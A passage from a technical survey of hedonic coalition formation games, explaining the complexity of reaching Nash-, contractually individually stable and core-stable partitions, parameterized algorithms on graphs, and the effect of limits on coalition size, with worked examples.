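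The players start in the coalitions {g,1,2,3} and {h,4,5,6,7}. Player 7 has utility 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 and would get 1 from g by switching. Nobody in her coalition values her. Players 1 and 2 want her to join them and player 3 does not, so she moves. Player 3 now has utility 0 and moves the other way. Players 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 then switch in turn. Only one player wants to move at each step, so the order is forced. After seven moves, all seven numbered players have changed sides, and after fourteen they are back where they started. Yet the coalition of all nine players is Nash stable, because everyone in the ring has utility 1 in it.

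Zech and Bullinger use such games to prove that it is hard to predict whether the players will reach a stable partition. They consider two questions about a given game and starting partition:

- Can the players reach a stable partition if they move in a suitable order? This is NP-hard if there is any game, with some starting partition, in which they must move forever.
- Will they reach one in whatever order they move? This is coNP-hard if there is a game in which they can move forever from a starting partition where some player is alone, but must stop if that player is removed.

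Any game without a stable partition is enough to prove both results, because its players must keep moving forever from every starting partition. To get a game of the kind needed for the second question, we can remove players one at a time until the moves from singletons must end. The last player removed is the one that the second question requires.

The theorems cover nearly every rule between NS and CIS that depends only on how much the players involved gain or lose, as long as larger gains never turn an allowed move into a forbidden one. They also apply to games in which players average their values instead of adding them.

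The proof for both questions uses the same construction, based on Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Players who represent elements gather in groups, and a player who represents a triple can join a group only if it consists of exactly her three elements. All the triple players start in a coalition with a player α. Another player, β, wants to be with α but dislikes the triple players. She can join α only after enough of them have left, which is possible only if the triples of those who leave form an exact cover. When β joins α, she leaves behind a player γ, who is then free to take part in a separate game.

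For the first question, the separate game cycles forever unless players like γ join its coalitions and end the cycle. For the second, the separate game stops unless γ is alone, in which case γ can start a cycle. In both cases, predicting what happens in the separate game requires determining whether an exact cover exists.

For voting rules, both questions are hard for every pair of thresholds except CIS, which requires unanimous consent from both coalitions. For instance, prediction is hard even if entry requires unanimous consent and exit requires the consent of 99 per cent. These results don't apply to some restricted games, including those with only friends and enemies, where IS and CNS moves always end quickly.

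Moves can also be more likely to end if players change their values in response to them. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) let the members of a coalition lower their value for someone who leaves them or raise it for someone who joins them. Under mild conditions, either change guarantees that the moves end for various notions of stability. In the two-player chase, suppose each reaction changes a value by 1. If a resents b for leaving, a's value for b falls from 1 to 0, and a stops following. If b appreciates a for joining, b's value for a rises from −1 to 0, and b stays.

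### Moves that harm nobody

A sequence of CIS moves always ends. If everyone starts alone, with utility 0, nobody's utility ever becomes negative, because CIS moves harm nobody. The players therefore reach a partition that is both CIS and individually rational, which is an advantage over the CIS algorithm.

Players who start alone can reach a partition quickly if they know which coalitions to join. Zech and Bullinger prove that if CIS moves can lead from singletons to a partition with k coalitions, then exactly n − k such moves are enough, where n is the number of players. In the original sequence of moves, each final coalition contains exactly one player who never moved. Every other member can skip all but her last move and join that player's coalition directly, in the original order of those last moves.

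These shorter moves are still allowed. A player who is alone needs no permission to leave, and she joins only people who accepted her in the original sequence. Some members of the coalition she originally joined may be missing because they moved on later, but she cannot have liked any of them, or she would have vetoed their departure. Her utility is therefore at least as high as it was after the original move.

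Finding the short sequence requires knowing the final partition, and reaching it by arbitrary moves can take exponentially many moves. Zech and Bullinger construct games with k(k + 1)/2 + k + 1 players in which players who start out alone can make at least 2^(k−1) moves. The players' positions work like a binary counter, and the values are very large. With k = 40, there are 861 players, who can make about 550 billion moves, although 860 would be enough. These games don't show that finding a stable partition is hard, because none of their values is negative and putting everyone together is therefore stable.

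A player can keep making CIS moves only if the people she likes are indifferent to her. If she joins someone who likes her back, she can never leave, and if that person dislikes her, she cannot join. Let s be the number of players who like at least one person who is indifferent to them. Zech and Bullinger find a sequence of at most s^s + n moves as follows:

1. Let the other n − s players move first. Each of them moves at most once, because she always ends up with someone who likes her.
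2. Let each of the s players move at most once, to the best available coalition that contains some of the others.
3. Let the players make any remaining CIS moves. Only the s players can still move, and only to join one another, so they can pass through at most s^s partitions.

Finding a partition that is both CIS and individually rational is therefore FPT with parameter s. In symmetric games and in games without zero values, s is 0 and n moves are enough. The bound on the number of moves is 3,125 + n when s = 5 and 10 billion + n when s = 10.

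Starting from singletons matters because, from an arbitrary partition, it is NP-hard to decide whether CIS moves can lead to an individually rational partition, even if every value is +1 or −1.

It appears to be still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm, by simulating moves or otherwise, can always find a partition that is both CIS and individually rational. The problem is unlikely to be NP-hard because it belongs to PLS. Its candidate solutions are the individually rational partitions, and each CIS move leads from one of these to another with higher total utility.

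## How hard is it to find a partition that no group wants to leave?

Deciding whether an additively separable game has a core-stable partition is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is probably harder than any problem in NP. There are exponentially many partitions, and even for a given partition, it can be hard to tell whether some group would do better on its own. Both difficulties remain on some very simple graphs where it is easy to find a Nash-stable partition if the game is symmetric.

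### Checking a partition and finding one

Checking a partition for Nash stability is easy, but to check it for core stability, we may have to consider every group of players, and 30 players can form more than a billion groups. If we are given a blocking coalition, we can confirm it quickly by adding up its members' values. A "no" answer therefore has a short proof, which puts the problem of checking core stability in coNP. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On core membership testing for hedonic coalition formation games*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete when preferences are additive.

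Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives a short proof for enemy-oriented games that reduces finding a clique of k vertices in a graph to checking whether a group wants to leave a given partition. Each vertex becomes a player, and adjacent vertices are friends. Each of these players also gets k − 2 new friends, who are friends with one another. All other pairs are enemies. The partition to check puts each original player with her new friends, so everybody has k − 2 friends and no enemies in their coalition. Only a group of at least k mutual friends could do better. The new friends have no friends outside their own coalition of k − 1, so such a group must be a clique in the original graph.

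The existence problem is to decide whether there is a partition that no group blocks. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this form, where we must decide whether there is a choice against which no counter-choice works. Both choices must have short descriptions, and we must be able to test quickly whether a given counter-choice works. The standard complete problem is ∃∀-SAT, where we are given a formula with two sets of variables, x and y, and must decide whether we can set x so that the formula is true for every setting of y. For "(x and y) or (x and not y)", the answer is yes, because we can make x true. For "(x and y) or (not x and not y)", the answer is no, because setting y to the opposite of x always makes the formula false.

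Woeginger points out that if checking a partition is easy, the existence problem is in NP. This is why the existence problem is only NP-complete for Ballester's games, whose input lists the coalitions each player finds acceptable. Any blocking coalition must appear in those lists, so we can check a partition by going through them. But existence can be easy to decide even when checking is hard. Friend-oriented games always have a core-stable partition, yet Chen and colleagues show that checking whether a given partition is core-stable is hard even if deleting a single arc would remove every cycle of friendship. In altruistic hedonic games, players also care how well their friends are doing. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof that checking is coNP-complete in every variant of these games, but the complexity of existence is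 still unknown.

In additively separable games, it is hard both to find a partition that no group wants to leave and to check that a given partition has this property. Sung and Dimitrov showed that deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-hard, and Aziz, Brandt and Seedig extended this result to symmetric games. Woeginger (2013), in *A hardness result for core stability in additive hedonic games*, then proved that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

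The difference between NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems matters in practice. Software for NP-complete problems has become very good, so Peters (2015), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, expects many realistic instances of Nash stability to be manageable. But finding a core-stable partition will probably take exponentially many calls to the same software.

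### A symmetric game with an empty core

The ring of five players from the second section has no core-stable partition, because the lone player and the one before her always form a blocking pair. That game is not symmetric, but symmetric games can also lack a core-stable partition, even though they always have a Nash-stable one. Hanaka and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on core stability, use a six-player example from Aziz, Brandt and Seedig.

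Number the players 1 to 6 around a ring. Neighbours value each other alternately at 4 and 5, starting with 4 between players 1 and 2. Players 1, 3 and 5 value each other at 3. All other pairs value each other at −20, which nobody can make up for, so a coalition must avoid these pairs. The only possible coalitions with more than two members are these:

| Coalition | Utilities of its members, in the order listed |
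|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 7, 9, 8 |
| {3,4,5} | 7, 9, 8 |
| {5,6,1} | 7, 9, 8 |
| {1,3,5} | 6, 6, 6 |

Suppose {1,2,3} is in the partition. Player 1 gets 7 and would get 8 in {5,6,1}. Players 5 and 6 get at most 5 each and would get 7 and 9, so {5,6,1} blocks. In the same way, {3,4,5} blocks if {5,6,1} is in the partition, and {1,2,3} blocks if {3,4,5} is in the partition. If none of the three groups is in the partition, players 1, 2 and 3 each get at most 6, so {1,2,3} blocks.

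The partition {1,2,3},{4,5},{6} is nevertheless Nash stable. Players 1, 5 and 6 would all gain by leaving together, but none of them would gain by moving alone.

Without player 6, the partition {1,2,3},{4,5} is core stable. Player 6 can get at most 9 from the other five, so if she has an outside partner worth at least 9 to her, she gains nothing by joining them. In larger games, a copy of these six players can therefore force an outside player to pair with the copy's player 6.

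### How the core encodes a formula

Peters proved that the existence problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for symmetric games in which each player has at most ten neighbours and no value exceeds 100 in absolute value. The same proof covers the strict core, whose complexity Woeginger's survey had listed as open.

The reduction is from ∃∀-SAT. We want to set x so that no setting of y makes the formula false. In the version that Peters uses, the formula is false exactly when every clause in a certain list is true. The partition sets x, and a blocking coalition corresponds to a setting of y that makes every clause true. The game has three kinds of parts:

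- **Clauses.** One player for each clause sits in a ring. She values each of her two neighbours at 13, the player for each literal in her clause at 5, and a private helper at 30. The helper cannot stand the others. To do better than 30, she needs both neighbours and at least one literal, which gives her at least 13 + 13 + 5 = 31. With one neighbour and three literals she would get only 28. So either every clause player leaves her helper or none does.
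- **The variables in y.** The players for "y" and "not y" are alone and cannot stand each other. Either would gladly join the clause players, but a group can include only one of them.
- **The variables in x.** The players for "x" and "not x" value each other at −10. They share a coalition with one of two further players, t and f. Player t is worth 14 to "x" and 20 to "not x", and player f is worth 20 to "x" and 14 to "not x".

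If t is in a coalition with "x" and "not x", then "x" has utility 14 − 10 = 4 and "not x" has utility 20 − 10 = 10. Joining a clause player would give either of them 5, so only "x" would leave, and the partition represents x as true. If f is with them instead, the partition represents x as false.

A group therefore blocks exactly when it consists of all the clause players and willing literals that make every clause true. The game has a core-stable partition exactly when no such group exists for some setting of x.

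Peters attributes the hardness to the size of blocking coalitions. In this game, any group that breaks up the intended partition must include every clause player, so checking only small groups won't find one. Limiting the number of different values doesn't make the problem easy either. Peters reports that Ohta and colleagues proved Σ₂ᵖ-hardness in 2017 for enemy-oriented games with neutral players, where the only values are −n, 0 and 1.

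### Checking a partition on a graph that is almost a star

Hanaka and colleagues study how graph structure affects both problems in symmetric games. They prove that checking is coNP-complete even on graphs with vertex cover number 2, by a reduction from Partition.

First multiply all the numbers by n, so that two different sums differ by at least n. Let s be the new total. The game has a player for each number, two central players x and y, and their partners x' and y'. These are the only values that are not zero:

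| Pair | Value |
|---|---|
| x and the player for a | a + 1 |
| y and the player for a | −a |
| x and x' | 3s/2 |
| y and y' | s/2 |
| x and y | s + 1 |

The partition to check is {x,x'}, {y,y'} and every number player alone. Neither x' nor y' can do better than in this partition. A number player gains only in a group with x, and x will not leave x' unless y comes too, because x values the number players too little. If x and y leave together, each number player who joins them gains (a + 1) − a = 1.

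Each number player who joins the group makes it better for x and worse for y. Player x gains only if the numbers in the group add up to at least s/2, where s is the total of all the numbers, and y gains only if they add up to at most s/2. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to s/2.

Multiplying the numbers 1, 2 and 3 by 3 gives 3, 6 and 9, so s = 18. Player x gets 27 with x', and y gets 9 with y'. Players x and y value each other at 19.

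| Numbers that join x and y | Utility of x (now 27) | Utility of y (now 9) | Blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 19 | no |
| 3 | 23 | 16 | no |
| 6 | 26 | 13 | no |
| 9 | 29 | 10 | yes |
| 3 and 6 | 30 | 10 | yes |
| 3 and 9 | 33 | 7 | no |
| 6 and 9 | 36 | 4 | no |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 40 | 1 | no |

The two blocking coalitions correspond to the two halves of the solution 3 = 1 + 2. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 5 instead, no subset adds up to 4, and the partition is core stable. The coalition that comes closest to blocking uses 1 and 2, and it gives x exactly the 36 she already has.

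On a tree, checking whether a partition is core stable takes only linear time. The algorithm picks a root and works up towards it. For each player u, it computes b(u), the most u could get from a group of herself and players below her in which every other member gains. The value of the edge between u and a child v is added to b(u) if it is positive and if v would gain, meaning that b(v) plus the edge value exceeds v's current utility. If b(u) exceeds u's current utility for any player u, the partition is not core stable. For example, suppose four players form a line with edges of value 2, 3 and 2, and the partition is {1,2},{3,4}, so each player's current utility is 2. With player 1 as the root, b(4) = 0. Player 4 would still get only 2 by following player 3, so b(3) = 0. Player 3 would get 3 by joining player 2, so b(2) = 3. This exceeds player 2's current utility, so {2,3} blocks the partition.

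The tree algorithm can decide about each child separately because a child affects only her parent's utility. In the game with x and y, each number player affects two central players in opposite directions.

### Other restrictions that might make checking easier

The hardness proof at vertex cover number 2 needs large values, so we might hope that checking is easy when both the graph and the values are simple. To test this, Hanaka and colleagues use two further measures of a graph:

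- The vertex integrity is the smallest number k such that we can delete some set of vertices and leave only connected pieces that have at most k vertices each, even after we add the number of deleted vertices to the size of the piece.
- The tree-depth is the number of rounds we need to delete the whole graph if we may delete one vertex from every connected piece in each round.

A path of 100 vertices has pathwidth 1, tree-depth 7, vertex integrity 19 and vertex cover number 50. In any graph, the treewidth is at most the pathwidth, the pathwidth is at most the tree-depth, the tree-depth is at most the vertex integrity, and the vertex integrity is at most the vertex cover number plus one. An algorithm that is fast for small treewidth is therefore also fast when any of the other four measures is small.

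In the following table, coW[1]-hard means that finding a blocking coalition is W[1]-hard, so that checking is probably not FPT.

| Parameter | Values of any size | Values polynomial in n | Values of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover number | coNP-complete at 2 | XP | FPT |
| Vertex integrity | coNP-complete at 3 | XP, coW[1]-hard | FPT |
| Tree-depth | coNP-complete at 3 | XP, coW[1]-hard | XP, coW[1]-hard |
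| Treewidth | coNP-complete at 2 | XP, coW[1]-hard | XP, coW[1]-hard |
| Treewidth and maximum degree together | FPT | FPT | FPT |

If the vertex cover is small, the algorithm tries every choice of which cover players join the blocking coalition. All other players have neighbours only in the cover, so this choice determines which of them would gain by joining. The algorithm then looks for a selection of these players that makes each chosen cover player gain too. This step is an integer program with one inequality per chosen cover player, which existing methods solve quickly if the values are small. For small vertex integrity, the algorithm does much the same with the pieces that remain after the deletion. With constant values, there are only a few types of piece, so the algorithm only has to decide how many pieces of each type take part in each possible way.

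With larger values there can be too many types. The hardness proof for vertex integrity extends the game with x and y from Partition to Bin Packing with k bins. Each bin has two players. One gains only if the bin's items add up to at least the capacity, and the other gains only if they add up to at most the capacity. Strong ties make all the bins' players leave together or not at all. Each item becomes k players, one for each bin, who dislike each other so much that only one of them can join the group that leaves. Deleting the 2k players for the bins leaves pieces of at most k players, so the vertex integrity is at most 3k.

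For tree-depth, checking is hard even if every value is +1 or −1. The proof is a reduction from a problem about a graph whose edges join people who dislike each other. The problem is to decide whether s of them can meet so that nobody dislikes more than d others present. Each person has d + 1 supporters, and she and they like each other, so she can meet d opponents and still have utility 1. An organiser likes all the supporters and currently has utility s(d + 1) − 1, so she needs at least s(d + 1) supporters to gain. Each supporter already has utility 1 from a friend, so she will come only if both the organiser and the person she supports do. The organiser can therefore gain only if at least s people come, and each of them gains only if she meets at most d opponents.

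The algorithm for treewidth keeps track of which members of a bag are in the blocking coalition and how much utility each has gained from it so far. This takes time (ΔW)^(O(t)), up to a polynomial factor. If players have few neighbours, the size of the values does not matter, because each player has at most 2^Δ possible utilities, one for each set of neighbours who might join. The running time is then 2^(O(tΔ)), up to a polynomial factor, which improves on the 2^(O(Δ²t)) of an earlier algorithm by Peters. The exponent has no logarithm, unlike the one for deciding Nash stability, because each player is either in the coalition or not.

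### Finding a core-stable partition when a few players touch every edge

In a symmetric game on a tree, a core-stable partition always exists and is easy to find. We can form one by putting two players together whenever a path of positive edges connects them. A tree has no cycles, so no two members of the same coalition dislike each other. Each player is with everyone she likes and no one she dislikes, so she cannot do better in any other group.

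Hanaka and colleagues prove that the existence problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even on graphs with vertex cover number 12. They reduce from a version of Partition with two lists of integers, A and B. The task is to decide whether we can choose some numbers from A so that no selection from B brings the total to exactly half the sum of both lists. For example, let A contain 1 and 3, and let B contain 2 and 2. The sum is 8, so half is 4. The answer is yes, because if we choose only the 1 from A, the possible totals are 1, 3 and 5. Choosing nothing from A fails, because 2 + 2 = 4.

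The game again has two central players, x and y. Each has a copy of the six-player game attached to her, so in a core-stable partition she must be with its player 6. The two players numbered 6 assign each other such negative values that they cannot be together, so x and y are in different groups. The player for a number a in A values x and y at a each and can be with either. If she is with x, this represents choosing a. The player for a number b in B values x at −b and y at slightly more than b. She also assigns both players numbered 6 such negative values that she cannot be with either, so she is alone.

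Now suppose x and y leave their copies and form a new group together. All the players for A will join them, because they get 2a instead of at most a. Each player for B gains slightly by joining. Hanaka and colleagues set the remaining values so that x gains only if the chosen numbers from A and the participating numbers from B add up to at most half the total, and y gains only if they add up to at least half. The partition is therefore core stable exactly when no selection from B brings the sum to exactly half. The vertex cover consists of x, y and five players from each copy.

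On the same graphs, the welfare algorithm from the third section finds a Nash-stable partition in a number of steps proportional to n, no matter how large the values are.

### Why the running time is double-exponential

Peters had already used Courcelle's theorem to show that the existence problem is FPT when t and Δ are both parameters. Hanaka and colleagues give an explicit algorithm, which translates the game into ∃∀-SAT:

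1. For every two players who share a bag, an x-variable records whether they are in the same coalition. For every three players in a bag, the formula requires these records to be consistent: if a is with b and b is with c, then a is with c.
2. For every player, a y-variable records whether she belongs to a possible blocking coalition.
3. The formula is true if the group is empty or at least one member does not gain. Whether a member gains depends only on which of her neighbours are with her in the partition and which are in the group.

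The variables in step 1 include pairs who are not neighbours, so the formula can follow a coalition along a path of any length.

An algorithm for ∃∀-SAT can work through the tree decomposition. For each partial partition, it must record every way in which a group that might still block could include the players in the current bag and their neighbours. There are about Δt such players, so there are 2^(O(Δt)) possible patterns. The recorded set could be any subset of these patterns, so the number of cases is 2^(2^(O(Δt))). The total running time has the same form, up to a polynomial factor. Checking a given partition takes only single-exponential time because it is enough to find one pattern that leads to a blocking coalition.

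Hanaka and colleagues also prove that, under the ETH, no algorithm solves the existence problem in time 2^(2^(o(p)))·n^(O(1)), where p is the pathwidth, even if the degree and all values are bounded by constants. Their reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a game of pathwidth O(log n), so such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), which the ETH rules out.

The pathwidth can be so small because a blocking coalition has to identify only one false clause. A partition encodes a truth assignment using two players for each variable, one tied to a partner and the other free. If the formula has 3n clauses, about log n binary digits are enough to identify any one of them. For each digit, the game has two long cycles of players, one for 0 and one for 1, and a blocking coalition must include exactly one of the two cycles. Each player on a cycle has a partner worth 9 or 10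 to her. Her two neighbours on the cycle are worth 5 each, so she leaves only if both of them do, and the players on a cycle therefore leave together or not at all.

Another cycle has a player for every place where a literal appears in the formula, and all of its players must join any blocking coalition. Each of them needs 1 more than her neighbours on the cycle give her. A chain of other players provides this extra 1 unless the coalition encodes the number of her clause. In that case, she needs the player for her literal, who can join only if the literal is false. A group can therefore block only if it encodes the number of a clause whose literals are all false, and the partition is core stable exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

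For symmetric games, the two notions of stability compare as follows:

| Problem | Nash stability | Core stability |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a partition | polynomial | coNP-complete, even at vertex cover number 2 |
| Does a stable partition exist? | always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Finding one at vertex cover number 12 | linear number of steps | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Dependence on t and Δ | t^(O(t)), for any Δ | 2^(2^(O(Δt))) |

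Without symmetry, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists takes time (Δt)^(O(Δt)). If Δt is 10 and we ignore constants, the bound is ten billion. For comparison, the double exponential 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

### Allowing only small groups to block

Players may find it hard to organise a large blocking coalition. A partition is k-core stable if no group of at most k players blocks it. For fixed k, we can check all these groups in polynomial time, so deciding whether a k-core stable partition exists is in NP. With 100 players, there are about 79 million groups of at most five, but about 19 trillion of at most ten.

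Hanaka and colleagues show that checking is coW[1]-hard with k as the parameter, even if every edge has value 1, so the exponent probably has to grow with k. Their proof resembles Woeginger's clique argument. Each vertex of a graph gets k − 2 private friends, who, unlike in Woeginger's argument, do not know each other. A player who shares a coalition with her private friends has utility k − 2, and a group of at most k players can offer her more only if it is a clique of size k.

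For k = 2, a symmetric game always has a stable partition. We can find one by going through the positive edges from heaviest to lightest and pairing the two ends whenever both are still alone. If two players are not paired when their edge comes up, at least one of them already has a partner she values at least as much, so she has no reason to leave. The procedure depends on symmetry, because in the ring of five players, single players and pairs are enough to block every partition.

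For k = 3, a stable partition is no longer guaranteed to exist. In the six-player game with an empty core, every partition has a blocking group of at most three players. Hanaka and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 3, even if the maximum degree and the values are bounded by constants.

The proof is a reduction from the problem of colouring a graph with three colours. Each vertex becomes nine players, three of whom stand for the colours. In a stable partition, two of these colour players have utility 10, and the third has utility 4 and marks the vertex's colour. For every edge and every colour, there is also a go-between, who has a partner she values at 9. She and each of the two players for that colour at the ends of the edge value each other at 5. If both ends have the same colour, that colour's go-between and her two colour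 players form a blocking coalition, in which she gets 10 instead of 9 and they each get 5 instead of 4. If the ends have different colours, at least one of each go-between's two colour players already has 10 and would not join.

Hanaka and colleagues suggest combining k with treewidth as parameters, since their hardness proofs for each one alone leave this possibility open.

### Limiting how much a group can gain

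Another relaxation rules out only groups that could leave and raise every member's utility by more than a factor of r. A partition with no such group is r-improvement stable. Fanelli and colleagues introduced this notion and the limit on group size in 2021, for games where players average their values. Demeulemeester and Peters (2024), in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, connect the two relaxations for a wider class that includes symmetric additively separable games.

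Suppose no group of at most q players blocks a partition, where q ≥ 2. Demeulemeester and Peters prove that in any larger blocking coalition, of size m, at least one member's utility rises by a factor of at most

1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a group of ten, the factor is 9 if no pair blocks, 5 if no group of up to three does, and 3 if no group of up to five does.

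The case q = 2 has a short proof. Let i be the member of the blocking coalition with the highest current utility, U. For any other member j, the pair {i,j} does not block, so the value they give each other is at most the current utility of i or of j, and therefore at most U. If the coalition has m members, i gets at most (m − 1)U from joining it. This factor is the best possible. If ten players all value each other at 1 and are split into pairs, each has utility 1 and no pair blocks, but each would have utility 9 in a group of all ten.

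The pairing procedure therefore always gives a partition with some guarantee, though a weak one if large groups can form. It can do better than this guarantee in particular games. In the six-player game, it makes three pairs in which everyone has utility 5. The group {1,2,3} blocks this partition, but player 1's utility rises only from 5 to 7.

Without symmetry, there is no such guarantee. Suppose three players are arranged in a circle, and each values the next at M and the previous at 0. Each currently has utility 1. In any pair, one player would get 0, so no pair blocks. If all three formed a group, each would get M, which can be arbitrarily large.

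In *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) instead allow at most a fraction ε of all possible groups to block a partition. Their algorithms find such partitions for values of ε that shrink rapidly as the number of players grows. The algorithms work for games where players rate a coalition by averaging the values, each 0 or 1, that they assign to its members, and for games where players care only about the size of their coalition. These results do not cover additively separable games.

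A related approach does work for games of friends and enemies. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, a standard one for learning from random samples. An algorithm sees a random sample of coalitions and must find a partition that a new coalition from the same distribution is unlikely to block. In enemy-oriented games, it forms the largest cliques first, like the procedure for exact core stability, but considers only cliques in the sample. It can ignore cliques that rarely turn up in samples, so it never has to search the graph for a largest clique.

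## What changes when the size or the number of coalitions is limited?

With an upper limit on coalition size, problems about stability against deviations by single players remain about as hard as before. A lower limit or a fixed number of coalitions changes more, because players may no longer be able to form a coalition alone. Some games then have no contractually individually stable (CIS) partition, and it becomes NP-complete to decide whether every player can have a utility of at least zero.

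Limits can also rule out every partition. Eight players cannot form groups of five to seven, because one group holds at most seven players and two groups need at least ten. Bullinger and colleagues show that n players can form k coalitions of λ to μ members each exactly when kλ ≤ n ≤ kμ, so an admissible partition exists if some whole number k satisfies both inequalities. If λ < μ, a partition exists whenever n ≥ (λ − 1)μ/(μ − λ). For groups of five to seven, this bound is 14, although every number of players from 10 on works.

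### The group that a player leaves behind

With size limits, a player can join a coalition only if it has room, and she can go off on her own only if λ = 1. It is less clear whether she may leave a group that would then be too small. A selfish player may not care, but a teacher might forbid the move. Bullinger and colleagues therefore define each notion of stability twice. NS, IS, CNS and CIS allow such moves, while the starred versions NS\*, IS\*, CNS\* and CIS\* forbid them. This makes the starred versions easier to satisfy, except when λ = 1, where the two versions are the same.

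The strongest starred notion, NS\*, does not imply the weakest unstarred one, CIS. Suppose four players must form groups of two or three. Players a and b dislike each other, as do c and d, and all other pairs like each other, with dislike counting as −1 and liking as +1. The partition {a,b},{c,d} is NS\* because nobody may leave a group of two. It is not CIS, because a could join c and d, which would make all four players better off.

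When players may not be alone, Nash stability no longer implies individual rationality. For example, if four players all dislike one another, the partition {a,b},{c,d} is Nash stable even though every player has utility −1, because joining the other pair would be worse.

### When a stable partition exists

In a symmetric game, the potential argument still works for the starred notions, so any admissible partition with the highest total welfare is NS\*.

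Under the unstarred notions, a symmetric game may not have even a CIS partition. Suppose a centre player and each of three others value each other at 1, all other values are 0, and groups must have two or three members. The four players can only form two pairs. Either member of the pair without the centre gains by joining her. The centre also gains, while her partner and the player left behind are indifferent, so nobody vetoes the move.

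Bullinger and colleagues use a star with 2λ players to extend this example to all limits with 2 ≤ λ < μ. Their proof overlooks that if μ ≥ 2λ, all 2λ players can form a single coalition, which is stable. Using a star with μ + 1 players instead fixes the proof. The centre's coalition can't be full, because that would leave one player alone, so there is always room for another player to join her.

Without symmetry, CIS\* is the only one of the eight notions that some partition always satisfies when an admissible partition exists. Two games with five players, who must form a group of three and a group of two, show how the others fail:

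- **No IS\* partition.** The players sit in a circle, and each values the next at 1 and everyone else at 0. Someone in the group of three has her next player in the group of two. She gains by joining that group, nobody there objects, and two players remain behind.
- **No CNS\* partition.** Players a and b value each other at −1, c values d at −1, d values e at −1, and e values c at −1. All other values are 0. The group of three contains either both a and b or at least two of c, d and e, so one of its members dislikes another. She can leave for the group of two, where she dislikes nobody, and no one wants to keep her.

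### How hard it is to find one

| Notion | Pairs and single players | Upper limit of 3 or more | Lower limit of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete if μ ≥ 4 and λ < μ |
| Individually stable | NP-complete | NP-complete | no general result |
| Contractually Nash stable | polynomial | NP-complete | no general result |
| CIS | polynomial | polynomial | CIS\*: polynomial if no value is zero or none is negative |

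This classification by Bullinger and colleagues is complete for games with only an upper limit. The corrected CIS algorithm needs little change. A player who founds or joins a coalition now brings only as many friends as the limit allows.

A CNS partition is easy to find when coalitions have at most two members. The algorithm goes through the players in any order. Each player who is still alone pairs up with the available player she values most, if that value is positive. She cannot do better later, and she vetoes any attempt by her partner to leave.

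This no longer works when groups of three can form, where the four-player game from the section on vetoes still has no CNS partition. If only pairs can form, {1,4},{2},{3} is stable because nobody else can join player 4.

Limiting coalitions to two players does not guarantee that an IS partition exists. The players in the ring of five from the second section never accept a larger coalition, so the ring still has no IS partition under this limit.

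When there is also a lower limit, the hardness proof for Nash stability reduces from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Each element has one player and each triple has μ − 3, so the players for a triple and its three elements exactly fill a coalition. Another player, the stalker, likes all these players, but they want to avoid her. She cannot enter a full coalition, so they are safe only if all their coalitions are full. Extra groups of three players fill the coalitions of triples that the cover does not use. The game also has enough indifferent players that a coalition with room always exists, because the lower limit may prevent a player from escaping the stalker by being alone.

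The proof does not settle the case of coalitions of two or three. If λ = μ, every coalition is full, so nobody can move and every admissible partition is stable.

For CIS\* with nonzero values, Bullinger and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a chosen number k of coalitions. One player at a time acts as a leader and takes the λ − 1 available players she values most, even if she dislikes some of them. She then adds more friends, as long as her coalition has room and enough players remain for the other coalitions to reach the minimum size λ. Any remaining players fill the coalitions from the last to the first, so unwanted players go to the leaders who chose last.

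### The highest total weight with small groups

In *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size*, Fioravantes, Gahlawat and Melissinos (2025) look for the partition with the highest total weight when coalitions have at most μ members. Their games are symmetric and have no negative values, so without the limit, putting everyone in one coalition would be optimal.

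If coalitions can have at most two players (μ = 2), finding a partition with the highest total value is a maximum-weight matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. If μ = 3, the problem is NP-hard, even if all values are 0 or 1 and no player has more than four neighbours. In coalitions of at most three, n players can have at most n edges inside their coalitions, and they reach n only if every coalition is a triangle. Finding the best partition would therefore show whether the graph can be divided into triangles, and deciding that is NP-hard.

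By the potential argument, an optimal partition is also Nash stable, but finding a stable partition can be much easier than finding an optimal one. For example, if all values are 0 or 1 and every player starts alone, the players reach a stable partition after at most one move per edge.

Fioravantes and colleagues extend the welfare algorithm from the third section to find the optimum on a graph of treewidth t. For each coalition with a member in the current bag, the algorithm also stores how many players the coalition has so far. The extended algorithm takes time (tμ)^(O(t)), up to a polynomial factor. For fixed t, this is polynomial whatever μ is, but the exponent of μ grows with t. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, because the problem is W[1]-hard with tree-depth as the parameter, even if all values are 0 or 1.

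When the vertex cover number v is small, μ matters less. The algorithm tries every way to divide the v cover players into coalitions. The other players share no edges with each other, so the weight each one adds to a coalition depends only on the cover players in it. The algorithm therefore uses matching to find the best assignment of these players to the free places in each coalition. The total time is v^(O(v)), up to a polynomial factor.

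Suppose x and y are the cover players, coalitions can have at most μ = 3 players, and the weights are xa = 5, xb = 4, xc = 4, ya = 4, yb = 1 and xy = 2. If x and y are together, there is room for one more player, and adding a gives a total of 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. If they are apart, each has room for two others. The best matching puts b and c with x and a with y, for a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Player a has utility 4 in this partition and would get 5 from x, but {x,b,c} is full.

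Under the ETH, no algorithm runs in time (μv)^(o(v + μ))·n^(O(1)), even if all values are 0 or 1. The treewidth is at most v, so neither algorithm's exponent can be much smaller.

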